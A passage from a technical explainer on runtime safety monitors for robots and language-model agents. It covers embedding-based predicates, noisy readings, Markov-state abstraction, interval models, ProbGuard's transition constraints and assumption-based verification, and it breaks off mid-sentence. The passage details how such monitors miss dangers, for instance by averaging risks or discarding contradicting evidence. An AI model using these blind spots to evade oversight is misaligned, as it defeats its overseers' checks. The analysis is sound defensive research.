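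Someone has to supply the correlation information that keeps the bound low, for instance by declaring that files in one folder are likely to share sensitive data. Someone must also describe what each command does to sensitive data, for example that copying a file preserves its sensitivity and that creating an empty file produces a clean one. No such description exists in advance for a script that the agent writes on the spot.

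### Predicates made from pictures

Some conditions are hard to express by comparing a sensor reading with a number. A person can easily see in a photograph that a gripper is holding a cup, but a programmer would normally need a separate detector for that condition, and perhaps another for "the gripper has dropped the cup". Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* that each added detector brings its own errors and may work only in the setting it was built for.

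An engineer instead defines the predicate by example, supplying one or more reference images of the condition. A pretrained network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar scenes usually end up close together. During a run, the monitor converts each camera frame in the same way and measures the distance from its embedding to the nearest reference embedding. The predicate is true if that distance is at most a threshold ε. The monitor can then combine such predicates using the temporal operators **G**, **F** and **U** as usual.

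In one example, the reference images show an object that the robot has not grasped, and ε is 0.409. Over four successive frames, the distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The first three frames count as "not grasped" and the fourth correctly doesn't, since the robot grasps the object in that frame. But the last two distances differ by only 0.024, so a slightly different ε could have changed the classification of one of them.

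Kapoor and colleagues set ε from recorded runs for which they know when the condition was true. One method picks the value that best balances missed frames against false detections. The other limits the misses. For each run, it finds the true frame with the greatest distance, which is the hardest to recognise. It then sorts these distances and sets ε to one near the largest. With forty runs and an accepted error level of 10%, ε is the 37th smallest. The predicate will then recognise *every* true frame of a new run with a probability of at least 90%.

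That guarantee requires the new run to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same conditions. A robot moved to a kitchen with different lighting may not meet this requirement. The guarantee also does not limit false detections. Missing a frame is the dangerous error for "there is a fire", but for "the agent is in the kitchen" it is a false detection, because the stove rule raises an alarm only when the agent is *out* of the kitchen. Loosening ε to avoid misses would therefore make that monitor less safe.

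The researchers tested the idea in three settings:

- In a simulation of a car on a flat map, the predicates agreed with the car's true position in more than 96% of frames. Most frames were easy negatives, however. For the zone the car had to avoid, 31% of the detections were false. The stricter method for setting ε raised the share of true frames detected at one goal from 83% to 93%, and lowered the share of correct detections from 87% to 79%.
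- On three simulated tasks with robot arms, the mean F1 score (which combines missed and false detections, with 1 as perfect) was 0.82. Two other monitors based on embeddings scored 0.79 and 0.75. All three did badly at sorting blocks, where the best score was 0.59.
- On five recordings of real robots, the mean F1 score was 0.81, against 0.39 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model that the researchers asked whether each step was complete. The embedding monitor got the order of the steps right in four of the five.

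The last comparison is weak evidence. It used only five recordings, and the rival was a small model from 2024, so a current one might do much better. The recordings also had no labels for the steps, so Kapoor and colleagues derived them from the gripper's readings. They counted the robot as "holding" whenever the gripper value was above 0.5, which would include times when the gripper had closed on empty air.

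The one failure in ordering came from a recording in which the network represented different steps similarly. The method's main assumption is that the network places safe and dangerous scenes far enough apart. Two photographs of a pan on a stove may be nearly identical even though the flame is lit in only one. Kapoor and colleagues concede that people cannot yet fully interpret these predicates. If the robot's controller uses the same network as the monitor, a single error in that network can again affect both.

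### When readings go missing or change on the way

Even a correct reading can be damaged before it reaches the monitor. Drone telemetry drops out, and messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order. In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) study readings that disappear, repeat, swap places with a neighbour or change value. Their logic separates what the system sent from what the monitor received, so it can express what the monitor must receive to be certain about what the system sent.

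If the channel may have changed the values of up to *l* readings, the monitor needs *k* + *l* reports of an event to be sure that it happened at least *k* times. For example, if up to two readings may be wrong, one or two reports that a door is open could be errors, but three reports prove that it was open at least once. Ferguson and colleagues also prove that no weaker condition is enough.

The result is less encouraging for a rule such as "never unsafe". To be sure that an event happened fewer than *k* + *l* times, the monitor must have received fewer than *k* reports of it. If one reading may be wrong, a monitor that has received no reports of the event can conclude only that it happened at most once, so no trace can prove that the unsafe state never occurred. Waiting for certainty is also a poor policy for raising alarms, because a real danger that lasts for one reading would never produce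 enough reports. A cautious designer would let the monitor act on the first report and accept some false alarms.

A second channel can help if it fails in a different way. Suppose two channels both report that a robot was in the kitchen, then the hall, then on the porch. The first channel may have swapped two neighbouring readings, and the second may have changed at most one reading. The monitor can then trust the first two readings. If the robot had really been in the hall first and the kitchen second, the second channel would have had to change both readings. The last reading remains uncertain, because the first channel could have swapped it with the reading that came after it, and the second could have changed it.

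Ferguson and colleagues prove these theorems but report no experiments. To use the theorems, an engineer has to know which kinds of damage are possible and set a limit on how much can occur. A fixed limit is hard to justify over a long run. A sensor that sends ten readings a second and gets one in a thousand wrong will produce about 36 errors an hour, so *l* keeps growing. The counting result is also a poor fit for perception errors. A network that fails to recognise a person in dark clothing may miss them in every frame, and more frames from the same camera won't correct the error.

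### Hand-written or learned?

Many predicates are partly hand-written and partly learned. *No_pedestrian*, for example, is a hand-written comparison with zero, applied to the output of a trained network. According to Wang and Wei, turning Apollo's data into predicates took about 250 lines of Python. A reviewer could read that much code easily, but it wouldn't show how often the network misses a pedestrian.

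Where a simple sensor measures the condition directly, a hand-written predicate is the better choice. A technician can turn the gas valve and watch whether *stove_on* changes, and if it doesn't, there are few possible causes. A learned predicate would add a training set, a threshold and a dependence on familiar conditions, for little benefit.

A readable predicate can still have the wrong meaning. For example, "the gripper is more than half closed" is clear, but it does not mean the same as "the robot is holding the cup". For conditions that people recognise by looking, a learned predicate may come closer to what the expert meant, provided that somebody has measured its errors on labelled examples from the place where the robot will work. A hand-written predicate needs the same test, and the Clopper–Pearson bound applies to both kinds because it depends only on how often the predicate was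 wrong.

A designer can also use both kinds and treat the stove as lit if either the valve sensor or a camera reports it. This causes more false alarms, but the monitor misses a lit stove only if both predicates fail at once. If the sensor misses 3% of cases and the camera misses 5%, the combined miss rate is 0.15% if their failures are independent, but it can be as high as 3%, the same as for the sensor alone, if the camera fails every time the sensor does. Testers have to run both predicates on the same difficult cases and count how often they fail together to learn which figure is closer.

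## What does the abstraction leave out?

Even with accurate predicates, the monitor loses information because it treats all concrete states with the same predicate values as one abstract state. For example, an agent may step onto the porch for a package or carry groceries in from a car parked down the street. Early in either errand, the stove is on, the agent is out of the kitchen and the clock is below ten minutes, so the monitor represents both situations as the same abstract state, "stove on, agent away".

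Omitting the errand doesn't affect a monitor that only reports violations, since the three predicates are enough to tell whether the present state is unsafe. A predictive monitor looks up the abstract state in a Markov chain and gets the same probability of staying safe for both errands. That probability is correct for both only if they are equally likely to lead to an unsafe state.

### When merged states still form a Markov chain

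In a Markov chain, the present state contains everything that helps predict the next one. Merging states can destroy this property. An observer who knows only "stove on, agent away" could predict better by also remembering how long the agent has been away, because an errand that has lasted eight minutes is probably a long one.

Merging is harmless under a condition called lumpability, which *Strong aggregation of the Markov chains associated with matching models* (2026) defines for a chain whose states someone has sorted into groups. Let $X_n$ be the concrete state at step n. For any two groups $B_i$ and $B_j$, and any two concrete states x and x′ in $B_i$,

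$$\Pr(X_{n+1} \in B_j \mid X_n = x) = \Pr(X_{n+1} \in B_j \mid X_n = x').$$

All the concrete states in a group must have the same total probability of moving to each group, though they may lead to different states within the destination group. *State aggregations in Markov chains and block models of networks* (2020) explains that when this condition holds, knowing the exact state within a group doesn't help predict which group comes next.

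*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) gives a textbook example about the weather in the Land of Oz, which is always sunny, rainy or snowy. The chance of sun the next day is the same after rain as after snow, so a forecaster who only cares about sunshine can merge rain and snow into "bad weather" without losing any accuracy.

*Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) cites a theorem of Kemeny and Snell that a grouping of states is lumpable exactly when the merged process is a Markov chain for every starting distribution, with transition probabilities that don't depend on that distribution. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) notes that the merged process usually isn't a Markov chain, and that there are too many possible groupings to search by trial and error. Ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways.

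The stove rule fails the condition because of its clock predicate. Suppose the monitor takes a reading every ten seconds. The agent can be in the unsafe state at the next reading if the clock is at 9:50, but not if it is at 0:10. Both moments belong to the same abstract state, "stove on, agent away", so a Markov chain over these abstract states gives the same probability of staying safe at minute one and at minute nine.

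The countdown that Wang and Wei use for driving rules with deadlines solves only part of this problem. For the green-light rule, the countdown has 103 states, which the monitor combines with the abstract states of the learned chain to track how much time remains. But the learned frequencies don't depend on the count, so a car that has sat at a green light for nine seconds has the same estimated chance of moving off in the next cycle as one that has waited for one second.

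With a language-model agent, even the concrete states may not form a Markov chain. Wang and Wei say such an agent chooses its actions based on the whole interaction so far. Two agents in the same place with identical sensor readings may act differently if one has been told to hurry. Unless the concrete state includes the conversation, it doesn't contain everything that affects the next step. Wang and Wei acknowledge that a coarse abstraction can leave out delayed effects and dependence on history, which would bias the risk estimates, and that their statistical guarantee doesn't cover this error.

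### Two errands, one probability

Suppose 90% of errands with the stove on are short, and 2% of these end in the unsafe state. The other 10% are long, and 60% of them end there. The risk that the monitor learns for "stove on, agent away" is the average:

$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.078.$$

The estimated probability of staying safe is therefore 92.2%. With the alarm threshold θ at 0.9, the monitor raises no alarm on any errand, including a long one whose real chance of ending safely is 40%, even though all three predicates are correct throughout.

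Recording more runs doesn't help, because the estimate only gets closer to the average of 7.8%, which is wrong for both kinds of errand. The estimate will usually fall within 1.7 percentage points of that average with 1,000 errands, and within 0.2 points with 100,000.

Comparing predictions with results wouldn't expose the problem either, because about 92.2% of the errands that the monitor gave a 92.2% chance of ending safely would end safely. The average risk also depends on the mix of errands in the recordings. If the household starts parking further away and 30% of errands become long, the true average risk rises to 19.4%, but the monitor will still use 7.8%.

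### Averages and worst cases

A designer can instead give each abstract state the risk of the most dangerous situation it covers. "Stove on, agent away" then has a risk of 60%, and the monitor warns as soon as a long errand begins, but also at the start of every short one. The table compares both approaches, and a third monitor that distinguishes short errands from long ones, over 1,000 errands at θ = 0.9.

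| Risk used for "stove on, agent away" | Warnings | Unsafe endings with a warning | Unsafe endings without a warning | Warnings on errands that would have ended safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 7.8% | 0 | 0 | 78 | 0 |
| Worst case, 60% | 1,000 | 78 | 0 | 922 |
| Separate risks, 2% and 60% | 100 | 60 | 18 | 40 |

Changing the threshold can't turn the first row into the third. At θ = 0.95 the averaging monitor would warn on all 1,000 errands, because it has only one probability to compare with θ. Whether the worst-case monitor is acceptable depends on what a warning triggers. Text messages on every errand would annoy the owner, who may learn to ignore them, but an agent that has to stop each time will never fetch a package.

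Tools for analysing known models often calculate a best and a worst case together. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes a program that does this by treating the abstraction as a game. One player makes the choices that come from merging states, and the other makes the choices already in the original model. This gives sound lower and upper bounds on the true probability. If the bounds are too far apart, Storm splits some of the groups of merged states and calculates again. The first bounds can be almost useless. In an example from *Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* (2011), the highest possible probability of reaching the target lay between 0.01 and 1. Following a loop in the program for one more iteration before approximating it narrowed this to exactly 0.01.

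Storm derives its bounds from a written model of the system, which nobody has for a household agent. An engineer also cannot recover the 60% from a record that contains only "stove on, agent away, 7.8% unsafe". Someone has to log a variable that distinguishes the errands, or specify the worst case from experience. An engineer who has logged that variable can usually turn it into a predicate, which gives the better result in the third row.

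### Adding predicates or history

The obvious predicate for the stove is "the errand leads beyond the porch". An engineer can look for useful predicates in the full recordings by splitting the visits to an abstract state by some variable and checking whether the groups have different outcomes. This method can't find a variable that nobody recorded.

Each new predicate can double the number of abstract states, so ten predicates can give 1,024 states and twenty can give more than a million. The frequencies estimated for a state are unreliable if the recorded runs rarely visit it. Wang and Wei used 30 runs for each household task or driving scenario, which would leave most of 1,024 states with little or no data.

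Computing time was a smaller problem in Wang and Wei's household tests. Calculating a probability from scratch took 430 milliseconds on average. When the program had calculated and stored the probabilities in advance, each decision took 13 milliseconds with 8 abstract states, 28 with 16, and less than 50 with 32. A language model takes much longer to choose its next action. Wang and Wei still name the growing number of states as a main obstacle to larger applications.

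A monitor can sometimes use history in place of a missing predicate. Suppose 95% of short errands end within five minutes, and all the long ones are still running at that point. Of every 100 errands, 14.5 are still in progress at minute five, including all 7.8 that will end unsafely. The risk is then 54%, so a monitor that tracks elapsed time would raise the alarm with five minutes to spare, even with no information about where the agent had gone.

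Splitting the first ten minutes away from the kitchen into one-minute steps raises the number of feasible abstract states only from 6 to 24. Keeping a general history adds far more states. If the monitor used the last three abstract states instead of only the present one, the 6 states could become 216.

### Refining after a false counterexample

Software can also search for the missing distinctions. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement*, present a method called LAR that learns a Markov chain from recorded runs and improves the abstraction step by step. (The lead researcher is Jingyi Wang, not the Haoyu Wang of ProbGuard.) The user supplies a limit on the risk, for example that a tank should run low in at most 20% of runs. LAR then works as follows:

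1. It begins with only the predicates that occur in the safety property, and translates the recorded runs into sequences of abstract states.
2. It arranges the sequences in a tree and merges two points only if they have the same predicate values *and* sufficiently similar futures. Moments that look alike can therefore remain separate states if their histories led to different results.
3. It calculates the risk in the resulting chain. If the risk is within the limit, it reports success and stops.
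4. Otherwise the chain contains a counterexample, a set of paths to the unsafe state whose combined probability exceeds the limit. LAR collects further runs of the real system to test whether these paths are really so likely.
5. If they aren't, it finds the transition that the chain overestimates most. It then trains a simple classifier to separate the concrete states that made this transition from those that didn't, adds the result as a new predicate, and starts again.

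In tests on three communication and hardware models and a simulated water-treatment plant, the coarsest abstraction was useless. Existing learning methods that used only the property's own predicate put the risk at 100% in every case, when the true values ranged from about 9% to 64%. LAR came much closer. Several of the benchmark systems needed only one or two rounds, but the plant needed many more:

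| Plant configuration | Rounds of refinement | States in the final chain | Risk in the final chain | Risk estimated from long simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 274 | 20.0% | 17.1% |
| Second | 12 | 930 | 14.1% | 13.9% |
| Third | 20 | 974 | 22.7% | 33.3% |

Even after 20 rounds, the third chain underestimated the risk by about a third. LAR required no further rounds, because the chain's figure was well within the 40% limit.

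Wang and colleagues start a new round of refinement only when the chain shows too much risk, as does the earlier method for known models in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008). This refinement removes false alarms but doesn't look for hidden dangers. If the limit for the kitchen is 10%, a chain with a risk of 7.8% passes, so LAR doesn't separate the errands. The 7.8% is correct for errands in general, but a monitor has to judge the errand in progress, and for that errand the figure can be badly wrong.

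### Intervals in place of single probabilities

A monitor can also account for uncertainty in its own model. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an autonomous plane approaching a runway while vehicles move on the ground. The plane's cameras show where the vehicles seem to be, and the monitor has to estimate the risk of a collision within a set number of steps.

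Skurka and colleagues start with a hidden Markov model, which is a Markov chain whose states the monitor can't see, together with the probability of each observation in each state. The monitor uses the observations so far to compute how likely each hidden state is, then averages the states' risks, weighted by those likelihoods. They call the monitor that does this with the true model the *ideal monitor*, because no other monitor with the same observations has a smaller mean squared error.

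An ideal monitor makes the best possible use of the observations available to it. If it observes only the three stove predicates, it would put the risk at 7.8% at the start of an errand, just as the averaging monitor does. A *cautious monitor* never estimates a lower risk than the ideal monitor on any trace. Its estimate could also be 7.8% here, so it wouldn't have to warn about the long errand either.

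Nobody knows the exact transition probabilities in practice, so Skurka and colleagues replace each one with an interval. The resulting interval hidden Markov model represents every ordinary hidden Markov model whose probabilities fall within the intervals. The monitor reports the highest risk that any of these models gives for the observed trace. If the true model is among them, the reported risk is at least as high as the true risk.

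The intervals start out almost as wide as possible and narrow as recorded runs come in. If a state occurred N times in the new data and a particular transition followed k times, each end of the interval moves according to

$$\text{new bound} = \frac{n \times \text{old bound} + k}{n + N},$$

where n is the weight given to earlier evidence. Take an interval from 0.01 to 0.99 with n = 10. After 90 visits and 27 transitions, it runs from 0.27 to 0.37. After only two visits and one transition, it still runs from 0.09 to 0.91, so the monitor stays wary of situations that it has rarely met. (When new data fall outside the old interval, the method uses a smaller n and reacts faster.)

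To use simulation time well, the program compares the lowest and highest risks that the intervals allow for sample traces. Where the gap is large, it simulates more runs from similar situations. With unlimited data, the monitor converges to the ideal one, provided that the learned model has the same states as the true one. People have to meet that condition by choosing the variables that define the states and using domain knowledge, such as Newtonian physics, to list the possible transitions.

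### How the interval monitor performed

The six test systems were themselves hidden Markov models, so the researchers could calculate what the ideal monitor would report.

| Test system | States | Steps observed | Steps predicted | Coarse variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snakes and ladders, 10 × 10 board | 101 | 15 | 5 | Yes |
| Two robots, smaller version | 1,001 | 10 | 20 | No |
| Two robots, larger version | 2,161 | 12 | 20 | Yes |
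| Airport A, less detailed | 1,170 | 15 | 25 | Yes |
| Airport A, more detailed | 10,760 | 125 | 35 | No |
| Airport B, with a larger noise model | 21,520 | 125 | 35 | Yes |

The monitors estimated the risk of a collision in the robot and airport experiments, and the chance of reaching the last square in snakes and ladders. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times, usually with 500 test traces.

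One experiment compared the interval monitor with a monitor based on an ordinary hidden Markov model, which treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. On the smaller robot system, the ordinary monitor underestimated the risk on almost half of the traces, though mostly by small amounts. The interval monitor's errors were almost all overestimates. The difference mattered most in an extra test of situations that are rare in simulation. The ordinary monitor had so few samples of these situations that it rated some very dangerous traces as low-risk, while the interval monitor overestimated the risk because its intervals were wide.

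The researchers also tried two model-free monitors, which learn to predict risk from observations without a model of the states. One used regression, and the other combined a neural network with conformal prediction, a statistical method for putting error limits on predictions. Both had as many samples as the interval monitor but were much less accurate. The regression monitor's error rates didn't follow the ideal monitor's as the alarm threshold changed, and the conformal one did badly throughout.

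This comparison favours the interval monitor. Its designers gave it the system's states and possible transitions, which the model-free monitors lacked, and the test systems were exactly the kind it assumes. Skurka and colleagues say the conformal method did poorly because it was designed for systems without randomness. The experiment supports using reliable knowledge of a system's states when it is available, but it doesn't show which approach is better for a household agent whose relevant states nobody can list.

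On the larger robot system, the interval monitor took 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary monitor, 1.6 for the conformal one and 0.003 for regression. System size was a more serious problem. The run on the full Airport B system didn't finish within twelve hours, and on the detailed Airport A system and the coarse version of Airport B, every method gave results far from the ideal monitor's. The researchers suspect that they stopped the learning too early and that collisions were too rare in the data.

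### When the model lacks a variable

In the coarse variants, the researchers withheld some of the system's variables from the learning program, so it had to treat different states as one. The proof of convergence doesn't apply to these models, since their states aren't those of the true system.

The interval monitor is designed to err on the side of caution, but on coarse snakes and ladders it underestimated the risk significantly, and at some alarm thresholds it missed more dangerous traces than the ideal monitor did. It still did better than the ordinary model, which underestimated the risk on more traces, and regression, which missed far more of the dangerous ones.

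The errands suggest how this can happen. Start again with an interval from 0.01 to 0.99 for the risk of "stove on, agent away", and n = 10:

| Recorded errands | Unsafe endings | Interval for the risk | Lowest probability of staying safe | Verdict at θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 5% to 30% | 70% | Warn |
| 1,000 | 78 | 7.7% to 8.7% | 91.3% | Stay silent |

With little data, the monitor warns on every errand, including the long ones. As data accumulates, the interval narrows around the average risk and the warnings stop, although the risk of a long errand is still 60%. The interval reflects uncertainty about how often the abstract state leads to danger. It doesn't account for the possibility that the state covers two situations with different risks, so a narrow interval isn't evidence that the abstraction is adequate.

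Withholding variables didn't always have this effect. The interval monitor significantly underestimated the risk only in coarse snakes and ladders, a toy system that the researchers included mainly as a sanity check. On the coarse version of the larger robot system, the monitor's estimates remained conservative, and directing the simulation to poorly understood situations brought them considerably closer to the ideal monitor's. How much a missing variable matters depends on how strongly it affects what happens next. Skurka and colleagues conclude that the monitor can come close to the ideal one only if people identify the relevant variables.

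## What happens when a transition declared impossible occurs?

Experts choose a predictive monitor's predicates and also specify which abstract states can follow which. For the kitchen, an expert might rule out a direct move from "stove on, agent in kitchen" to the unsafe state, because the agent must be out of the room for one minute before it can have been out for ten. The monitor treats this transition constraint as true. When a run breaks it, some monitors discard the evidence, while others report that the run doesn't fit their model.

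### Why experts rule out transitions

Some rules forbid undoing an irreversible change, such as a broken cup becoming whole again. Others forbid states that contradict themselves, such as an object being in two places at once. An expert who removes such a state also removes every transition into or out of it. *Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025), an earlier version of the ProbGuard work, lists both kinds of rule, along with rules about which states an object's type allows (a stove can be on, but a cup cannot).

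There is also a statistical reason. Recorded runs are often few, so many transitions that could happen never appear in them, and simple frequencies would give those transitions a probability of zero. Smoothing corrects this by adding a small imaginary count to each transition. If smoothing applied to every pair of states, it would also give the broken cup some chance of repairing itself, so the monitor adds imaginary counts only to transitions that the experts permit. In ProbGuard, the probability of moving from state s to state t is

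$$P(s \to t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{n_{st} + \alpha}{n_s + \alpha\, m_s} & \text{if the experts permit the transition,} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if they forbid it.} \end{cases}$$

- $n_{st}$ is the number of times that t followed s in the recorded runs.
- $n_s$ is the number of recorded moves out of s.
- $m_s$ is the number of successors that the experts permit for s.
- α is the imaginary count for each permitted successor. ProbGuard uses α = 1.

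### One constraint, two verdicts

A small household chain with invented numbers shows how much one constraint can matter. It has four states: "on, in kitchen", "away" (the stove is on and the agent has been out for less than ten minutes), "unsafe", and "done" (the meal is ready and the stove is off). In the recordings, 16 of the 20 moves out of "on, in kitchen" led to "done" and 4 to "away". From "away", the agent got back in time six times out of seven and otherwise stayed out too long. The example leaves the "away" frequencies unsmoothed so only one row changes.

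If the expert forbids the direct jump to "unsafe", "on, in kitchen" has two permitted successors. Smoothing gives "done" a probability of 17/22 and "away" 5/22. An agent that returns to the kitchen faces the same risk r as before, so

$$r = \tfrac{5}{22}\left(\tfrac{1}{7} + \tfrac{6}{7}\,r\right), \qquad r = \tfrac{5}{124} \approx 0.040.$$

If the expert permits the jump, there are three successors, with probabilities of 17/23, 5/23 and 1/23. The equation becomes

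$$r = \tfrac{1}{23} + \tfrac{5}{23}\left(\tfrac{1}{7} + \tfrac{6}{7}\,r\right), \qquad r = \tfrac{12}{131} \approx 0.092.$$

The probability of staying safe is 96.0% with the constraint and 90.8% without it. At an alarm threshold θ of 0.95, the monitor warns only without the constraint, although the recordings are identical and contain no jump.

Statisticians would call the list of permitted successors part of the prior, the estimate the monitor starts from before it has any data. Its influence fades as data accumulate. In the next table, the ratio of "done" to "away" stays at 4:1 and only the number of recorded moves changes.

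| Recorded moves from "on, in kitchen" | Risk if the expert forbids the jump | Risk if the expert permits it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 53.3% |
| 5 | 5.4% | 20.5% |
| 20 | 4.0% | 9.2% |
| 200 | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| 2,000 | 3.5% | 3.5% |

A constraint therefore matters most in states that the recorded runs rarely visit, which often include dangerous ones. At θ = 0.95, the monitor stays silent either way with 200 moves and warns either way with five.

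In the driving experiments, ProbGuard does not use smoothing. The simulated cars stayed in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time, and moves between states had probabilities below 1 in 100,000. After 10,000 visits to a state, an imaginary count of one would give an unseen successor a probability of about 1 in 10,000, ten times that limit. Wang and Sun use plain frequencies because, with smoothing, their strongest statistical guarantee would require an impractical number of runs. But plain frequencies give every transition missing from the recordings a probability of zero, the same as a transition an expert has forbidden.

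### How an agent can skip a state

The expert is right that an agent must be out of the kitchen for one minute before it has been out for ten. But the constraint applies to consecutive readings, and Pro2Guard takes a reading at each of the agent's decision steps. Suppose the agent fetches a package from a neighbour as a single action that takes twelve minutes. The reading before the action is "on, in kitchen". At the next reading, the stove is still on and the agent has been out for more than ten minutes, so the record jumps directly from "on, in kitchen" to "unsafe".

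Forbidding the jump is especially harmful here because a monitor that reads only between actions can warn only before the agent leaves. At that moment the agent is in "on, in kitchen", the state whose risk the constraint lowers.

An engineer could set the monitor to take readings at fixed intervals shorter than ten minutes, so that "away" appears at least once on every long errand. The constraint would then be true of the records as well. If the agent's software can't provide readings during an action, the expert should permit the jump and accept more false alarms until there is enough data.

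### When recorded runs contradict the expert

Suppose the recordings contain two such jumps in addition to the 20 moves above. The algorithm in the 2025 version checks each recorded pair of states against the constraints and counts only the permitted pairs. It therefore leaves the two jumps out of the calculation, and the risk remains 4.0%.

The 2026 version, called ProbGuard, counts every observed pair. As printed, its formula gives a forbidden transition a probability of zero but keeps its occurrences in the total $n_s$. The denominator is now 22 recorded moves plus two imaginary ones, so "done" gets 17/24 and "away" gets 5/24. These add up to 22/24, but the transition probabilities from a state in a Markov chain must add up to one.

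| Treatment of the two jumps | Done | Away | Unsafe | Sum | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 algorithm, expert forbids the jump | 17/22 | 5/22 | 0 | 1 | 4.0% |
| 2026 formula as printed, expert forbids the jump | 17/24 | 5/24 | 0 | 22/24 | 3.6% or 13.8% |
| Expert permits the jump | 17/25 | 5/25 | 3/25 | 1 | 17.9% |

The middle row has two possible risks because software could handle the missing 2/24 in different ways. A program that sums the paths to "unsafe" gets 3.6%, lower than if the jumps had never occurred. One that sums the safe paths gets an 86.2% chance of staying safe and raises the alarm at θ = 0.95. A program might also reject the chain, or rescale the row and return to 4.0%. These results come only from reading the formula, and the released code may handle the case differently.

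Either way, the expert's mistake can hide the evidence against it. A simple precaution would be to count the forbidden transitions in the recordings and show the expert the number before anyone deploys the monitor, because a result such as two jumps in 22 moves would be hard to dismiss.

The same applies while the agent is running. Pro2Guard looks up the risk of the current abstract state and doesn't use the previous one. If the agent jumps to "unsafe", the monitor intervenes because the agent is now in a dangerous state, which is too late. If a broken cup appears whole, the monitor looks up a new probability and continues, even though something in its inputs must be wrong.

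### A verdict for broken assumptions

Other monitors do check whether a run fits the model. In assumption-based runtime verification, the monitor receives a safety property and a model of how the system may behave. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2019) adds a fourth verdict, out-of-model, to true, false and inconclusive. The monitor checks only the runs the model permits and returns out-of-model if none of them fits the observations.

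An earlier method of this kind, by Leucker, assumed that the system always follows the model and left the output undefined if it didn't.

The monitor can't list all the runs, since there may be infinitely many, so it keeps two sets of possible states. H contains the states the system could be in now if the property will hold over the whole run, and V contains those it could be in if the property will fail. At each new observation, the monitor replaces every state in each set with its permitted successors, then deletes those that disagree with the observation or can't be part of a complete permitted run. The verdict depends only on which sets are empty.

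| Set H (property holds) | Set V (property fails) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Not empty | Not empty | Inconclusive |
| Not empty | Empty | True |
| Empty | Not empty | False |
| Empty | Empty | Out-of-model |

Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019) point out in *NuRV* that the last row can't occur without a model. Without one, every finite trace can continue, and each continuation either satisfies the property or violates it.

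With the property "never unsafe" and the constraint that forbids the direct jump, the verdict is inconclusive while the agent is in the kitchen and then away, because both sets have members. If the next reading is "unsafe", H becomes empty and the verdict is false. But if "unsafe" comes straight after "on, in kitchen", the constraint forbids that transition, so both sets become empty and the monitor returns out-of-model.

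If the stove is on and the readings show that the agent has been gone for twelve minutes, but the verdict is out-of-model, a controller that acts only on "false" would do nothing. The monitor's set of possible states is empty and no later observation can add a state to it, so the verdict stays out-of-model until somebody restarts the monitor. Designers should treat out-of-model as an alarm, or also run a monitor without constraints, which would report the violation at once.

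An out-of-model verdict can also appear when nothing dangerous has happened. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to exact times and gives an abstract example. In concrete terms, suppose a device must send a signal within 10 seconds of starting and produce no error in its first 20 seconds. Under the model, no error occurs within 10 seconds after a signal. The device sends signals at 5 and 15 seconds, so at 15 seconds the monitor can already return "true". If an error then occurs at 22 seconds, the verdict changes to out-of-model, although the device met its requirement.

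### When a wrong assumption passes unnoticed

Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2021), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, describe a water heater that should eventually bring the tank to 100 degrees whenever someone switches it on. In their model, the temperature rises by 10 to 20 degrees per step while the heater works and falls by 10 to 20 per step while it doesn't (within the limits of 0 and 100). Once on, the heater stops only because of a fault, and faults are permanent. The monitor reads 0, 20 and then 10 degrees. It can't observe faults, but only a fault explains the drop, so it returns "false". Without the model, its verdict would be inconclusive, because the water might still reach 100 degrees later.

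Now suppose the heater is healthy and somebody has topped up the tank with cold water. The readings are again 0, 20 and 10, and the verdict is again "false". The verdict is wrong because the model leaves out cold water, but the monitor gives no sign of trouble because a permitted run with a fault fits the readings. If the person had poured in enough cold water to bring the temperature down from 60 to 10 in one step, no permitted run would fit and the monitor would return out-of-model, so whether it detects the mistake depends on how much water the person adds.

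The same team's 2019 experiments show how good assumptions can help a monitor. In a simulated bottling line, a fault at step 4 left a bottle without one of its two ingredients. The monitor with a model of the line returned "false" at step 6, and the one without it at step 10, when the bottle reached the final position. Cimatti and colleagues also built monitors for 55 common patterns of temporal formula, with and without the assumption that a certain condition begins at most twice. For eight patterns, the monitor could reach a verdict only with the assumption. The assumption allowed earlier verdicts for fifteen, though for only five of these did the difference appear in more than 50 of 500 random traces.

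All of those random traces obeyed the assumption, so no monitor could return out-of-model. The experiment measures the benefit of a correct model, but not how often a real system would contradict its model or how soon a monitor would detect the contradiction.

### Checking physics with ModelPlex

For cars, aircraft and industrial plants, engineers can often write the permitted transitions as equations of motion. They can then prove before deployment that every run of the model is safe, but the proof is of little use if the model is wrong. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) illustrates this with a proof about a bouncing ball, noting that renaming the file "car" and repeating the proof does not make any car safer.

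*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) turns a model proved safe into a runtime monitor that checks whether the model permits a run from each measurement to the next. If the system started in a state that the proof covers and every pair of consecutive measurements passes, the proof also covers each new state, as *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains in applying the method to rules for self-driving cars. If a pair fails, the proof no longer applies and a fallback controller takes over.

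Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. Let x be the present amount of water, m the maximum, f the flow that the controller chooses and ε the longest time between two of its decisions. The pipes can carry at most one litre per second in either direction. If the next measurement is x⁺ and comes t seconds later, the model requires

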